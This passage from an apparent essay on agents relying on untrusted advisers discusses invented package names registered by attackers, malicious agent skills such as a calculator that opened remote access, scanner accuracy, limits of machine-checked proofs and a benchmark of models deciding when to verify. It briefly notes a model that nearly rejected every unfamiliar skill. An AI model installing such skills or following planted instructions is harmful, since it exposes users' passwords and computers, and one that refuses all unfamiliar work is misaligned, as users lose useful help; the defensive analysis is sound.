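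So far, few of these names seem to have been registered. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the other registered names. Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names but found no sign that this led to more registrations, although the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

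Names that already exist may be the bigger problem. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for invented names. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup would have passed them all. The detector caught them by classifying each name on ten features of the name and its registry entry. Attackers can adapt to that too, for example by registering a name early and leaving it harmless until it looks established.

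### Malicious skills

Agents also install skills, which combine written instructions with code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a skill typically runs with all the permissions of the user who installed it. One skill found in the study was presented as a calculator, but its code opened a connection through which an attacker could control the user's computer.

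Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287 skills. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The registries removed them all. More than half of the malicious skills came from a single attacker. The true number may be higher, because the first search could have missed some, and a skill that waited longer than the 60-second limit before attacking would have looked harmless.

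The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, roughly 20% of the total. With the costs in the earlier example, a check would clearly be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.16%. At 0.16%, a check that costs 3 is worthwhile only if a malicious skill would cost more than about 2,100, which is quite possible when the skill can read every password on a computer.

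Automatic scanners are easy to run, but they provide weak evidence. In a test of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) found that Cisco's scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones. That gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The table applies these results to the two marketplace figures.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious | Chance that a passed skill is malicious |
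|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 29% | 4.6% |

Nearly everything the scanner flags is harmless when malicious skills are rare. When they are common, even a skill that passes is risky enough to justify a second check, by the earlier threshold of 3.3%.

Making a scanner stricter or more lenient mostly trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner with different settings flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but caught 2.5% of malicious ones, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% but also flagged 62.4% of harmless skills. Scanners also often disagree with one another, as three did on 23,702 of 61,990 listings (38%) in *After the Party* (2026). *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traces some missed attacks to harmful instructions in ordinary language, which fixed rules can't recognise,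 and others to scanners that found the problem but rated it too minor to block the skill.

### What a proof leaves unproved

The strongest check on code is a mathematical proof that the code has a certain property, with a computer checking every step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

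EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 test programs that use the libraries, not to the whole of each library. They show that none of these programs will crash, break the rules for safe use of memory or fail one of its own built-in checks on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a model of a particular kind of processor running one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

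*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the stated property is the one people want. In one example, a language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct answer is 45.) The language model specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

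A fault can also lie in the software that a proved program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof didn't cover the supporting code that all Lean programs rely on, and that code contained a memory error.

Proofs are unusually useful when an adviser's interests are hidden, because the agent can run the checker itself and doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Letting the adviser choose what to prove is risky, because a package that steals passwords could come with a valid proof that it never crashes. The agent or its principal should therefore decide which property matters before looking at the proof.

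### Products and the right to return them

A shopping agent can check a laptop's price, memory and processor model against other sources before it buys. These checks protect well against overpricing, which satisfied buyers may never notice, but they don't reveal a worn battery. If the agent asks the seller for a battery report, it gets further advice from the seller rather than verification.

A right to return the laptop helps in a different way, by making a mistake cheaper. Suppose a bad laptop would cost the principal $400, and a $10 inspection before the sale catches 90% of bad ones. The inspection is worth paying for if the chance of a bad laptop is above 2.8%. If the principal could return the laptop at a total cost of $30, that threshold would rise to 37%. The agent could then test the laptop in the first days after delivery instead. Testing would reveal a battery that runs down in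 an hour, but not a hinge that will break after a year, and it helps only if the seller honours the return policy.

### Security guidance that may never visibly fail

An agent that follows security guidance may never find out whether the guidance was good. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a break-in each year if it follows good guidance and a 5% chance if it follows bad guidance. A year without a break-in has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, so an agent that was 50% confident the guidance was good should become only 51% confident after one such year, and 60% after ten. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because some break-ins go unnoticed.

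Since the agent can't learn much from results, it has more reason to limit the harm a mistake can do. It can try a change on one machine first, keep a copy of the old settings or grant access that expires after a day. If such steps reduced the harm of bad advice from 100 to 5, the check from the first example would be worth doing only when the chance of bad advice was above 67%.

The agent should ask whether it can undo the harm a change might cause, since reversing the setting may not reverse the harm. In the wiki case, an administrator can turn two-factor authentication back on in a minute, but an intruder may already have copied the company's files. The agent should get approval from the principal or a trusted official source before making a change like that, even if it looks easy to reverse.

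Limited permissions can also protect the agent from attacks that no check detects. The calculator skill needed a network connection only to reach its attacker, since arithmetic doesn't require one. An agent that ran it without network access would have been safe from that attack even if every scanner had passed the skill. Limits are useful for honest software too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites earlier researchers who observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky because it has too much authority. Limits help less with skills that need sensitive access to do their job, such as those that send payments.

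### Testing the maxim "when in doubt, verify"

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) measured how well models decide when to rely on an imperfect partner and when to check it. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. At each step, the model could take actions such as relying on a partner's work, paying for a test, helping the partner or using a backup. The instructions gave all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best action at every point.

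| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

Many of the mistakes had small consequences. On average, the models' choices fell short of the best available action by 0.2% to 8% of the difference between the best and worst actions.

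In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began. Testing was the right choice in 42 and a waste in the other 32. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their later losses by only 0.046.

In 17 of the 32 cases, neither test could have reduced later costs, even if it had been free. Claude Sonnet 5 still bought a test in 15 of those 17. It had reason to doubt its partners, but no test result would have led to a better decision. An agent would make the same mistake if its principal had to have a laptop, only one model could arrive in time, and the agent researched that model's reviews anyway.

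"When in doubt, verify" does poorly as a general rule here. Always buying a test would have been wrong in 32 of the 74 scenarios, and never buying one would have been wrong in the other 42. Besides how much it doubts the adviser, the agent also has to consider what it would do after each possible test result.

The maxim is easier to defend outside the benchmark, where an agent doesn't know the exact chance of bad advice and skipping a needed check can do far more harm than making a needless one. If installing a malicious package would lose 10,000, and a check still costs 3 and catches 90% of them, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one package in 3,000 is malicious. Always checking unfamiliar code before installing it will rarely be a mistake. The benchmark results also don't show how well models choose checks against an adviser that adapts, because most partners in it were unreliable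 rather than dishonest.

The maxim also leaves out what an agent can learn without paying for a test. In 15 other scenarios, the best first step had a slightly higher immediate cost but showed how good a partner was. In one of them, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve two advisers' routes. Reserving both cost slightly less in the first round (1.837 against 1.860), but it showed only that at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

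GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative step in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet when Chu and Huang offered similar information as a paid audit in seven matched scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 bought the right audit every time. It seems to choose useful information more readily when the option is labelled a check. A shopping agent could also learn how reliable a tool is by making a few cheap purchases on that tool's advice alone, but it should take into account that a dishonest tool may give good advice while the stakes are small.

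With better estimates of a partner's reliability, models corrected some mistakes but also got wrong some decisions they had previously got right. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

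### The case for ignoring unvetted advisers

An agent could avoid all these calculations by using only advisers that its principal has vetted. One reason to do so is that agents have difficulty discounting advice. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, agents lost about twice as much from malicious advice as they gained from helpful advice, and a warning in their instructions removed less than half of the damage. An agent that doesn't consult unknown advisers can't be swayed by them. It also doesn't reveal its principal's budget and needs to an unknown operator, which could use them to choose a more persuasive pitch. And if most agents ignored unknown advisers, sponsors would have less reason to pay those advisers for recommendations.

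The case for ignoring advice is strongest when the agent can't check it or undo the harm. If good advice gains 20 and bad advice loses 100, an agent that can't check should ignore the adviser when the chance of bad advice is above about 17%. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2%. An agent will rarely know enough about an unfamiliar adviser's security guidance to be confident that the risk is below that.

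The main objection to refusing advice is that good advice is often valuable, and nobody notices what is lost without it. For example, an agent that rejects a warning about a newly discovered flaw in a package will keep using that package. If it rejects every unfamiliar skill, as one model nearly did in the tests described earlier, it may be safe but useless. An agent that ignores advisers can also still be biased, because it would fall back on its training, which may be out of date and may favour well-known brands, or on web pages written by interested parties.

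Vetting has limits too. An operator can change its tool after the principal approves it, and a short approved list shuts out honest newcomers, some of which might be better than the approved tools.

In many cases, the agent can use an unvetted adviser to find options without relying on it to choose among them. Finding a repair for a security hole may take hours, while testing a proposed one takes minutes, so a suggestion can be valuable even from a source the agent doesn't trust. The agent can extract the proposed change, discard the argument for it, and run its own tests with limited permissions. The adviser can still waste the agent's time or slip in something the tests miss, but it can't get a change accepted by being persuasive. The agent can likewise check the price and specifications of a laptop the adviser suggests. This approach offers little protection when the advice is to trust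 a new security provider with the company's passwords, because the agent has no comparable test to run and can't take the passwords back once it has shared them.
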